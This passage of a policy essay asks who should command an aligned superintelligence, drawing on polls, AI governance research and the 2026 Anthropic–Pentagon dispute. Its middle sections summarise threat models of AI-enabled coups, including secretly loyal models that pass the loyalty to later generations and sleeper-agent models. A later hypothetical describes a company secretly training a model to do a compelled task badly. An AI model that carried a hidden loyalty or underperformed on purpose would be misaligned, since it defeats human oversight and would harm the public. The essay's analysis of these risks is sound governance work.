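The results depend heavily on the options respondents are given. The technology industry comes first in Balara's figures only because the pollsters split government into three options, which together add up to 61%. Yet when Morning Consult, which ran the ITIF survey, asked people to choose between companies and the military, most of those who chose a side chose the companies. These results are compatible, since people may want governments to restrain companies and companies to be able to refuse governments. Many respondents also knew little about the subject. In the ITIF survey, 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute with the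 Pentagon, and in Bryson Gillette's, the respondents who knew least about AI's abilities put technology companies first.

More recent polls show strong demand for government action but little faith in the people who would take it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from October in which about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control, but few thought either party had an advantage in handling AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% support independent safety standards for AI companies. But CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that majorities of every age group and education level are doubtful about government policy.

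Even a lopsided result would not settle who has the right to decide. All these respondents were Americans, and the decision would bind other people too. Telling a pollster that scientists should decide does not give them the power to do so, which would take a law or a treaty. People can also prefer an illegitimate arrangement. In Forethought's survey, 64% approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, but their approval would not make such rule legitimate. Bryson Gillette asked about developing superhuman AI, not about whom it should obey afterwards, although 65% of respondents did consider the concentration of power in its creators a good reason not to build it. The polls are more useful for testing claims to a mandate. They do not show that the public wants a developer to rule or that it trusts the current American government with the job.

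### Judging one's own power

Courts don't let people judge their own cases, and the same principle applies to developers. A developer that decided who may command its superintelligence would also be deciding how much power and money it kept for itself. Even well-meaning people find reasons for what suits them, so someone with less at stake should decide.

Karpf (2026) makes this argument in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to Amodei's September essay. Karpf is writing about who should slow AI down, but a developer has even more at stake in who commands an aligned superintelligence. Karpf accepts that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, but notes that he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public. The company was telling investors about a $30 trillion market. Karpf also says that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because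 they would make its rivals adopt testing and auditing that it already does. Karpf expects the company to revise the proposals if they get in its way.

Karpf's best example is the embedded evaluator. Amodei compares such evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf thinks that without that backing, pay alone would undermine the evaluators' independence. If they earn what Anthropic's engineers earn, the money will come from people invested in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf expects the relationship to resemble the one between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

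Karpf overstates when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei had asked in June for a regulator that could block releases. A proposal that suits Anthropic can also still be a good one. If a law requires tests for biological weapons, outsiders can judge whether the tests work, whoever suggested them. A company's plan for who should command its superintelligence is harder to judge, because there is no neutral test for how much power its leaders should have. A company's conflict of interest therefore matters more when it proposes who should hold power than when it proposes most safety rules.

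The principle also applies to governments. A president or defence ministry deciding who could command a superintelligence might well choose to command it themselves, and Amodei ranks democratic governments above AI companies among possible abusers. If the principle disqualifies a company, it also disqualifies any part of a government that would then give the orders. It supports dividing the decision among bodies that can check one another, such as a legislature, courts and foreign partners, more than it supports moving the whole decision from one office to another.

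Forethought compares private and government-led projects and finds serious dangers in both. Nobody has designed or tested corporate governance for controlling political power. A privately built AGI would by default answer to the chief executive or to the company's governing structure. If it answered to the chief executive, Forethought expects something close to autocracy. If it answered to the governing structure, the chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it and the largest shareholders, or ignore them once the system made that possible. Even if none of this happened, the largest shareholders would still hold power over everyone else. Democratic government has a better record of controlling political power than anything else people have tried. Forethought also expects the state to take over a successful private project eventually, but hastily and without involving other countries.

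Forethought, however, thinks a company is the least likely candidate to become a de facto world government. The company's own government starts with far greater force, can monitor the company, and can seize it if it becomes too powerful. Nobody has that kind of power over a government's own project. Other countries might threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips, but these threats work less well against a coalition that contains the whole supply chain.

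The choice therefore depends on how likely a project is to end up ruling and how badly it would rule if it did. Government leadership probably makes a project more likely to end up ruling, but also makes its rule less bad. Forethought leans towards governments but does not estimate the size of either effect, and its case depends on the governments staying democratic. This is another reason it wants several governments involved, since the others could resist if one became authoritarian.

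*Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* offers a company-based alternative in which the public could buy shares in the companies building AGI. One commenter objected that this would legitimise a huge windfall for founders and early investors, who the commenter believed had made the world more dangerous. Wider share ownership would spread the gains, but people who couldn't afford shares would still have no vote.

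### When one company refuses

Suppose four developers agree never to let one person command a superintelligence, and a fifth declines. The four cannot fine the fifth, inspect it or shut it down, but a government can. If a rule must hold for every developer, it therefore has to come from governments.

*Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a plan that fails if Sam Altman or the head of Google says no "is no plan at all". Even a willing chief executive would not be enough. If Altman tried to close OpenAI, the company and Microsoft might well replace him, and if OpenAI did close, another developer would carry on. The article therefore recommends that policymakers consult experts on chips, data centres and monitoring foreign compliance, and give the developers no veto.

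That argument is for a worldwide halt to the race to build superintelligence, which the book predicts will kill everyone no matter who builds it. A single refusal would wreck such a halt. With rules for using an aligned system, the effect of a refusal depends heavily on which company refuses. The other four developers might keep their agreement without much harm if the fifth is years behind, but the agreement may be worthless if the fifth is in the lead.

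Rules on how a superintelligence is used are also harder to enforce than a halt. A government can look for large data centres and track chips without relying on a developer's account of its models, but this will not show whose orders a model follows. That depends on the model's training, its system prompt and who has an account. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that the only information available about developers' commitments is what they choose to disclose, and that they do not have to justify their safety decisions before any forum. A legislature could change that, though perhaps slowly. Even then, its inspectors would need to know what to ask for and how to tell if an answer was complete. A government that depends on the developer for this knowledge may have full legal authority and still mostly approve whatever the developer shows it.

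Refusal is also a problem between countries. The same page lists DeepSeek, a Chinese company, among those that could refuse, and American law alone cannot stop it from training a model in China. A rule for every developer therefore needs an agreement among states, and a state can refuse too. Governments have stronger tools against one another than companies have, including trade restrictions and force. But these tools can be dangerous, and the enforceability argument depends on governments being willing to use them.

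### Keeping to harms that everyone rejects

The fourth argument would keep safety bodies out of the matter altogether:

1. Almost everyone rejects human extinction and a permanent loss of human control, but people disagree deeply about who should hold power.
2. Work on the shared dangers can therefore win support from all sides, while in work on who holds power one side's gain is often another's loss.
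3. People who fear that the wrong group will get AGI first have a reason to race, and racing makes the shared dangers worse.
4. Organisations devoted to safety should therefore concentrate on the shared dangers.

A version of this argument appears in *evhub's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum discussion in which Evan Hubinger, whose team stress-tests Anthropic's alignment work, asked what the company should do differently. One participant wanted Anthropic to give the risks of extinction and complete human disempowerment clear priority over risks that arise because people have different values. The participant argued that worry about other people's values had caused much of the danger, because the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI acted largely out of fear that someone else would reach AGI first and impose their values on the world.

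Other sources give the third premise some support. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"* mentions people who said that fear of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, left them no choice but to start their own AI companies. These are second-hand stories about unnamed people, but they are consistent with the premise. Forethought sees a similar danger between states, where the prospect of a world government makes countries outside the project more likely to steal the model, cut corners on safety or attack. If Anthropic announced that a coalition of democracies would one day command its superintelligence, the Chinese government might well try harder to build its own first.

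It is also possible to address power without choosing who should win. In the same thread, another participant asked Anthropic to adopt safeguards against coups. This participant argued that just as a constitution should stop any leader from becoming a dictator, an AGI project needs a structure that stops a leader or small group from adding secret clauses to the model's written rules or using the AIs to defeat internal rivals. These safeguards do not favour America over China or one party over another, and almost everyone loses if somebody gets round them. The first participant was probably thinking of humanity losing power to AI, but losing it to a few people who own an AI could be just as permanent for everyone else.

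The third premise gives developers a reason to address power in their safety plans. People who race because they fear what a rival would do with AGI have less reason to race if they can see that no winner, including the rival, could use it to rule them. A plan that doesn't address power does nothing to reassure them. The argument for a narrow remit therefore gives a developer good reason not to pick the world's rulers, but little reason to leave limits on its own leaders out of its plan.

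## The argument that developers cannot leave the matter out

Critics of the developers' position argue that a company may end up deciding who commands a superintelligence even if it has no right to. First, they say, a developer acts before any law does so on the questions of who will hold power once the system is aligned. Second, a safety plan that omits these questions still leads to an answer, because the system will respond in some way to whoever gives it orders. Third, rivals and governments act early, based on their guesses about who will control the system. If these claims are right, a developer cannot leave the matter to governments just by keeping it out of its safety plan.

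### The company moves first

When a model finishes training, its developer holds the weights, the numbers that make up the model, and so can run it. The developer also controls the training process, so it can change the model's rules, and keeps the list of accounts, so it decides who can use the model. The developer has therefore provisionally answered most of the questions about power before any official has heard of the model.

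Anthropic made decisions of this kind throughout 2026. It strictly limited distribution of Claude Mythos Preview from early April, as *Behold Mythos!* recounts, and later launched Mythos 5 alongside Fable 5, a version for general use with tighter limits on what users can do. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the current Fable model passes many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models, and security teams and life scientists can apply for fuller access. Anthropic may well choose sensibly among the applicants, but it is deciding who has access to a powerful system without having waited for a legislature to set the rules.

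Governments find it hardest to intervene while a model is still inside the company. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compare AI with other dangerous industries. American nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit detailed trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before testing begins. AI regulators mostly know only what the company tells them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require risk summaries, but these need not include the underlying test data, and neither law provides for independent verification. A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would let regulators demand code and weights, but they would first have to know which company to investigate. Kwon and Casper call the problem circular, because regulators need information to oversee a company but can get that information only through oversight.

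*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers disclose the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of their internal models. As part of the governance disclosure, a developer could state who may give a model orders, so that a regulator would at least know what the company had decided.

### An order always gets a response

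A company with a very capable model would soon face awkward requests from its own teams. Kokotajlo (2025) gives examples in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay for the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The security team wants to know which employees might be leaking, the lawyers want help against lawsuits, and the communications team wants to beat the company's critics. Kokotajlo also asks whom the model should side with if the company's leaders and the government come into conflict.

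The model can obey an order, refuse it, ask for someone else's approval or alert an outsider. Ignoring the order amounts to refusing it. If the developer has never considered the case, the model's response depends on whatever behaviour its training happened to produce, and a model trained above all to be helpful will probably obey.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, illustrates this with a company that builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers. The company trains the system to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical constraints as well, but management successfully argues that these would harm productivity. Giving the next model a secret loyalty may not be illegal, so the system would do it if an executive asked. No one in the debate over productivity intended to make a coup possible.

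A defender of the developers could fairly reply that failing to foresee an order is different from approving it, if nobody had thought of the order. That defense is weak when the order is to help with a chief executive's bid for power, because researchers have described such bids in detail and Anthropic's constitution already tells Claude not to assist them.

### How AI could replace a plotter's supporters

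According to Forethought, there were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely have them. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how military coups work. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters seize a radio station and announce that the generals are with them, and if nobody contradicts them, the claim starts to come true. Afterwards, the new rulers still need other people to keep the country running. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back.

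Sufficiently capable AI could replace both the soldiers needed for a coup and the people who run the country afterwards. By this, Forethought means systems that surpass top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. It identifies three risk factors.

Leaders could have an AI workforce that is openly loyal to them. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd and a civil servant can leak a memo, but the machines that replace them will do neither if their developers train them to put the leader's orders first. Davidson thinks current American law might allow the military to program its robots simply to obey the president as commander in chief. Such a design is easy to defend because leaders have real authority, and it might receive very little scrutiny in a war or a pandemic.

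AI systems could also be secretly loyal to someone, and Forethought describes how such a loyalty might spread. In its scenario, a chief executive replaces the research staff with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation then passes the loyalty on, and eventually the army deploys systems that these AIs designed. Researchers have already built "sleeper agent" models that hide their goals until they can act on them. In 2025 Forethought thought it would still be very difficult to corrupt a prominent model unnoticed because doing so took so much technical work, but if AI systems did that work, there might be no human colleagues to notice.

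Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities. Rising costs, faster research or a government takeover could leave one or two projects far ahead of the rest. Within a project, executives could demand unmonitored access, arguing that it made them more productive, while automation replaced everyone else who needed the model for their work. The executives could then use the model to design weapons, hack an army's machines or plan how to weaken the courts.

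These dangers make one another worse. An openly loyal workforce can insert secret loyalties, and people with exclusive access to the best AI can hide those loyalties from auditors with weaker tools. Davidson suggests that 10% of an army's AI systems might be enough for a plotter if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

Forethought calls the risk of a coup "alarmingly high", but its evidence consists of scenarios, past coups and a few experiments. The scenarios assume AI far beyond what existed in 2025, and several assume that armies have automated much of their fighting. The report doesn't estimate the probability of any of them. Still, someone who is quite unsure how likely a coup is can want to know who could prevent it.

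Whether developers can leave the matter out of their safety plans depends on the danger. A legislature or defence ministry can refuse to buy robots that put one person's orders first, because it can ask to see their rules before signing the contract. Governments can also limit exclusive access to some extent, for instance by not merging all development into a single project, though the developer still controls access within the company. But only the developer can keep secret loyalties out at the start. By the time a ministry tests a system, a corrupted model may have helped to build it, and the system may try hard to pass. A law can require precautions during training, such as the audits and security measures that Forethought recommends, but the developer's staff have to carry them out.

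The person at the developer who is best placed to prevent a secret loyalty may be the one it would serve. Part of Forethought's answer is that many leaders might consider seizing power only if they happened to have an easy opportunity. Precautions already in place could therefore stop most attempts, even if a determined leader could eventually remove them.

### Rivals and governments react early

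In *Alignment is not enough* (January 2023), Alan Chan imagines that a company called Onus announces an aligned AGI tomorrow, with a certificate that the system will do what the company intends. Chan expects governments, terrorist groups and other companies to try to get hold of it. Onus would face cyberattacks, and the American government might find a national security reason to seize the system. Another company might build its own aligned AGI within a few months.

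It would take far longer than that to set up a legitimate body to take control. Someone would have to persuade the most powerful states to join, and work out the details and how Onus could transfer the system safely. If this work starts only after Onus has succeeded, whoever seizes the system first may decide how it is used, and if that is the United States government, nobody is likely to take it back. By waiting, Onus would lose the chance to let others decide.

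The certificate might not stay useful for long, either. Chan thinks an alignment method is more likely to work only up to some level of capability than at every level. Competitors would be tempted to push past that level to win customers. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar pressure, in which those who do not put gaining power first are likely to lose influence to those who do, even if the AI is aligned.

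If Onus asked its superintelligence to plan the handover, Chan argues, people would distrust the plan because it came from Onus's own machine, and Onus would probably need force, or the threat of it, to keep the government away in the meantime. Chan also doubts that Onus's leaders would simply wait and do nothing drastic. They might start by asking for treatments for the 100 deadliest diseases, find that health systems were too slow to use them, pressure some officials, and end up helping their preferred candidate into office. This story of temptation proves little, since some people do give up power, but a developer that relies on its leaders' restraint ought to explain why they are likely to give up power too.

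### The case against building AGI in secret

A company that expects others to act against its system has a reason to hide it. Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that a new capability typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of it. He predicted that the leaders of an AGI project would try to lengthen the delay because they would fear a public backlash, faster rivals and a government shutdown. The leaders of the Manhattan Project hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding.

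But Kokotajlo thinks the company would tell the White House. Otherwise, an employee might blow the whistle and the government might close the project. If the president was already involved, a whistleblower would look like a traitor. Only a few dozen people would then be checking whether the system was aligned, and they would report to a similarly small group of executives and officials. Kokotajlo thinks they would most likely end up with a misaligned system they believed was aligned. If the system was aligned, the group could use it to take over the government. Even people with no such ambition might cling to power if they feared being tried for their earlier recklessness.

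A developer that defers to the government could truthfully say it had involved the government even if it had told only the president and a few advisers. Congress, the courts and the voters would not know, yet they are the reason a democratic government has more standing than a company to make these decisions.

Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make the race more dangerous. He changed his mind because he came to believe that rivals were racing about as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would find out whatever the American public was told. He points out that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. He would like chief executives to promise not to build AGI in secret, and companies to publish their internal models' scores once those models pass certain benchmarks. He would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access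 to the models, while keeping the weights private. He accepts that some bad actors would learn things sooner.

Part of the prediction came true in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI kept their strongest models internal, as Mills reported, and the government knew about the weaknesses in cryptography before the public did. There was good reason for the delay, because attackers could have used the details. But some of the companies' progress became public when an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. The public therefore knew that a stronger model existed, but knew much less about who could use it and for what.

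### How long a law takes

The critics also assume that legislatures are slow compared with developers. The European Union's AI Act, one of the most ambitious AI laws so far, is a good test of this assumption. The European Commission proposed it 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the law firm Cooley, the Act's obligations have taken effect in stages since it entered into force, and an amending law of July 2026 postponed some of them. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* explains that the necessary standards and support measures were not yet in place.

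| Stage of the EU AI Act | Date | Time since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | 21 April 2021 | – |
| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as law enforcement | 2 December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| Duties for AI in the safety components of products | 2 August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

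OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (Ruberry, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026) and released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later, on 17 November (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). At that rate, OpenAI could release about 16 models in the time the AI Act took to go from proposal to entry into force.

This comparison exaggerates the problem a little. GPT-6.2 Astra was an improved version of GPT-6 Astra, scoring 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. If a major new generation arrives once a year, only three would fit into the same period. Some laws also take effect much faster. California's legislature took up SB 53 in January 2025, and the law took effect about a year later. A legislature also doesn't need a new law for every model. A rule that no single person may command a model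 would work as well for OpenAI's tenth generation as for its sixth.

But SB 53 contains no such rule, and its quarterly reports on internal use are slow by the developers' standards. Kwon and Casper note that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act defines which changes to a system require an update between reports, so a company could replace its main internal model before the next report is due. This is a good reason to pass general laws early. Until legislatures do, the developer's own rules will largely determine who can command a new model on its first day.

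### How far one company controls the first system

No company currently seems to have the kind of lead that would support the claim, sometimes made by critics, that developers uniquely control the first superintelligent systems. In September 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. By November Anthropic was ahead again on many tests in its own comparison. Anthropic reports scores of 49.1% for its Fable 5.2, 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark. Gemini leads on a test of business workflows, with 53.9% against 51.4%. Some gaps are larger, and Fable 5.2 scores about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra on a test of remote freelance work.

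A company's public models are weak evidence of how capable its internal models are, but Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses in cryptography within a few months of each other, which suggests that neither was far ahead in that field.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are months behind the best closed ones. Mistral, a French company that makes them, told Axios that open models are "the check" on the concentration of power. Others worry about who else will use them. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI behind open models, while Amodei called for tighter controls on the chips and techniques that help China build powerful models. Governments can also overrule a developer, as the United States did in June 2026 when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its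 two most capable models.

So "uniquely" is too strong, but the argument from prior control doesn't depend on it, because each developer is the first to control its own system, whether there is one developer or five. Competition mainly affects how much damage one company's leaders could do before somebody stopped them.

Even that protection has limits. If five companies supply an army and one of them has corrupted its systems, the plotter may already have more than Davidson's 10%. Someone who downloads an open-weight model also needs a lot of computing power to run as many copies as a leading developer can. The American government withdrew models it already knew about, which it could not do with a secret one.

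A close race may also not stay close. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that if growth keeps accelerating, a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger, even when everyone is on the same path. Suppose two companies make identical progress, but one started three months later. If capability doubles every six months, the leader always has about 1.4 times as much as the follower. Now suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The leader has twice as much as the follower nine months after starting, and nearly five times as much after a little over eleven months, though the follower is still only three months behind. Nobody knows if AI research will speed up this way, but a developer that expects it to should not count on rivals to restrain the people who run it.

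Tight competition strengthens the critics' case in one respect. Chan would worry less if one company led by several years, because there would be time to set up a legitimate body before anyone else caught up. Today's leads are much shorter, so the competition that counts against any one developer having unique control is also a reason to plan early.

### Holding power without claiming it

Asking companies to plan for the power a superintelligence would give them could encourage them to use it. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects less to a decision that Anthropic later reversed than to the fact that "they assumed the decision was theirs to make". A detailed corporate plan for commanding a superintelligence might become a constitution that nobody voted for. A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay argues that good intentions would not help, because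 a developer that makes its system loyal to humanity holds just as much power as one that makes the system loyal to itself, and everyone else still has to rely on the developer to be nice.

Konwinski has a good case against a company choosing the world's rulers, but a developer can have a duty to avoid deciding by default without having a duty to decide. Someone who finds a wallet in the street has no right to the money, but still has to put the wallet somewhere. Keeping it safe and telling the police leaves the question of ownership to others, while forgetting it in a drawer means keeping it without ever having chosen to. Without choosing a ruler, a developer can likewise make sure that no one person can command the system alone, keep a record of the orders it receives, tell people outside the company that it exists, and avoid uses that would be hard to undo.

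The commenter is still partly right, because even a temporary arrangement requires choices. If several people must approve an order, the company has to pick them. If the system must refuse to help with a coup, someone has to define a coup. Forethought asks what an AI should do in a constitutional crisis when different authorities disagree about what is legal. A rule to always obey the president, or to always obey the courts, would settle that crisis in advance.

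A company can't avoid such choices, but it can make them easy for others to reverse. It can restrict its own leaders first, set an end date for the arrangement, and publish the terms so that a legislature can overrule them. Such a plan would give the company much less power than a plan for running the world. It would also give the company less power than having no plan, because the chief executive would then be free to decide and the legislature would have no published terms to overrule.

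## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, Anthropic and the US government publicly disagreed over who sets the limits on a powerful model. Anthropic refused to let the American military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic continued to refuse, the government declared the company a risk to national security and told federal agencies to stop using its products. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day. By June, the government was also intervening in which models the public could use.

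### The terms and the ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

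Anthropic could not monitor or enforce these limits, because it could not see the military's prompts and could not alter or shut down a model it had delivered. If an officer had used Claude to track American protesters, the company would probably not have known unless somebody told it.

In autumn 2025, while discussing a new military platform for AI, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's AI contracts. Meanwhile, Amodei exchanged drafts by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon.

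Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none of them would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to the country, while the second treated it as essential to it.

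Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing that "we are very close here".

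The designation was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. On 5 March, Amodei told customers that the designation covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts, and that Anthropic would challenge it in court (*Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei, 2026).

### What each side wanted

Hegseth's main argument was about authority. He wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people should determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". This is a strong argument, which applies the argument from legitimacy to war. A company that sells trucks to the army does not choose where the army drives them, and few people would want a software company to choose the country's military operations.

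The Pentagon also had a practical worry. Michael declared in court papers that Anthropic's leaders had said in December the military would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its red lines. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other part in operational decisions. But having to call a supplier during an attack is a real problem for a commander, and the company would have had a say in the cases nobody had foreseen.

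The Pentagon's distrust grew further after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the questions raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, still warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines" at a hearing in May.

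Anthropic gave technical and political reasons for its limits. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that in surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A manufacturer can properly raise these technical objections about its own product, but they would no longer apply if the product improved. The political reason was that Anthropic believed AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and better models would strengthen that objection.

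Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, presented Anthropic as a willing supplier and the first to put frontier models on the government's classified networks. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, said that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic was therefore claiming a right to withhold its product from two uses, which is much less than a right to direct the military.

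Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If that was true, the two sides largely agreed on what the military should do with Claude in 2026, but disagreed about who would decide if the law or the Pentagon's plans changed. They also disagreed about uses that might be lawful but that Anthropic would still consider mass surveillance, such as buying the location records of millions of Americans from data brokers and having an AI assemble them into a history of each person's movements.

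The Pentagon had a much stronger claim than Anthropic to decide how it fights. Its claim that a supplier must sell to it for every lawful purpose was weaker, and it did not need that claim because it could have bought from another supplier. Kelly Dunbar, Anthropic's lawyer, made this point at the May hearing. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose its vendor but objected to the attempt to cut Anthropic off from other customers as well.

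### OpenAI's agreement

Altman announced OpenAI's deal on 27 February. He wrote that the Pentagon agreed with two of OpenAI's principles: a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* added a third limit, on high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI said the deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's, and that it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

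Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* calls this perplexing, since the first two limits look the same as the demands that had just caused Anthropic's negotiations to fail. The most likely explanation is the wording. Altman said that the Pentagon already "reflects them in law and policy". A limit that only repeats existing law adds no new restriction on the Pentagon, whereas Anthropic wanted limits that would apply even where the law set none. "Human responsibility" is also looser than a ban on autonomous weapons, because a commander can be responsible for a strike that no person individually approved.

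Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argues that limits tied to the law still leave room for surveillance, because American governments have stretched the meaning of "technically legal" to cover sweeping programmes. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, replied that the agreement did not permit the analysis of bulk data bought from brokers. Outsiders could not tell who was right because OpenAI offered no proof of what was in the contract, as The Intercept (2026) complained. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI was a rival that had just taken Anthropic's customer.

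OpenAI revised the agreement the following week. It said it would join an ongoing forum on new AI capabilities, privacy and national security, and hoped the changes would make it easier for other developers to work with the Pentagon. The quick revision suggests that OpenAI itself saw gaps in the first version. The forum would let the company raise objections, which is much weaker than a contractual right to refuse.

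### Accepting an authority and refusing to help it

Altman has said that an elected government should have more power than private companies. He has also pledged that OpenAI would not take part in mass domestic surveillance even if it became legal. The pledge seems to contradict the principle, because passing laws is how an elected government uses its power.

The two statements are compatible if the principle is about making rules and the pledge is about taking part. A doctor can accept that a parliament may introduce the death penalty and still refuse to give the injection. The parliament loses nothing it was entitled to, since it can look for another doctor. Similarly, if Congress legalised mass surveillance and OpenAI declined to help, the law would stand, and the Pentagon could buy a model elsewhere or build one.

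This defence gets weaker as the company becomes harder to replace. If a country has only one doctor, that doctor's refusal in effect abolishes the death penalty, whatever the parliament voted for. Hegseth could say in February that he had many other vendors, but he could not have said so if he were dealing with the only company with a superintelligence, whose refusal would work as a veto. Altman would then have to give up either the principle or the pledge.

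A law might also compel OpenAI to cooperate, much as Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic. If OpenAI then obeyed, its pledge would have lasted only as long as the government allowed. If it refused openly, argued its case in court and accepted the penalty, it would still be recognising the government's authority, as conscientious objectors do. But if it pretended to obey and secretly trained the model to do the job badly, it would be putting its own judgement above the law in a way nobody could correct. Altman's two statements are therefore consistent for a supplier that refuses openly and can be replaced, but they leave open what OpenAI would do if it were irreplaceable or legally compelled to cooperate.

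Amodei made the same two points in his February statement, writing that the Pentagon makes military decisions but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide what it asked for. The two chief executives agree more in principle than their companies' quarrel suggests. They differed mostly over how far a contract should go beyond the law and how much trouble they would accept to get those terms.

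### Two courts

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* covers the case in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
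| Risk that the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| First decision | 26 March: suspended the measures | 8 April: declined to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Punishment for speech? | Yes | No, exclusion for refusing a contract term |
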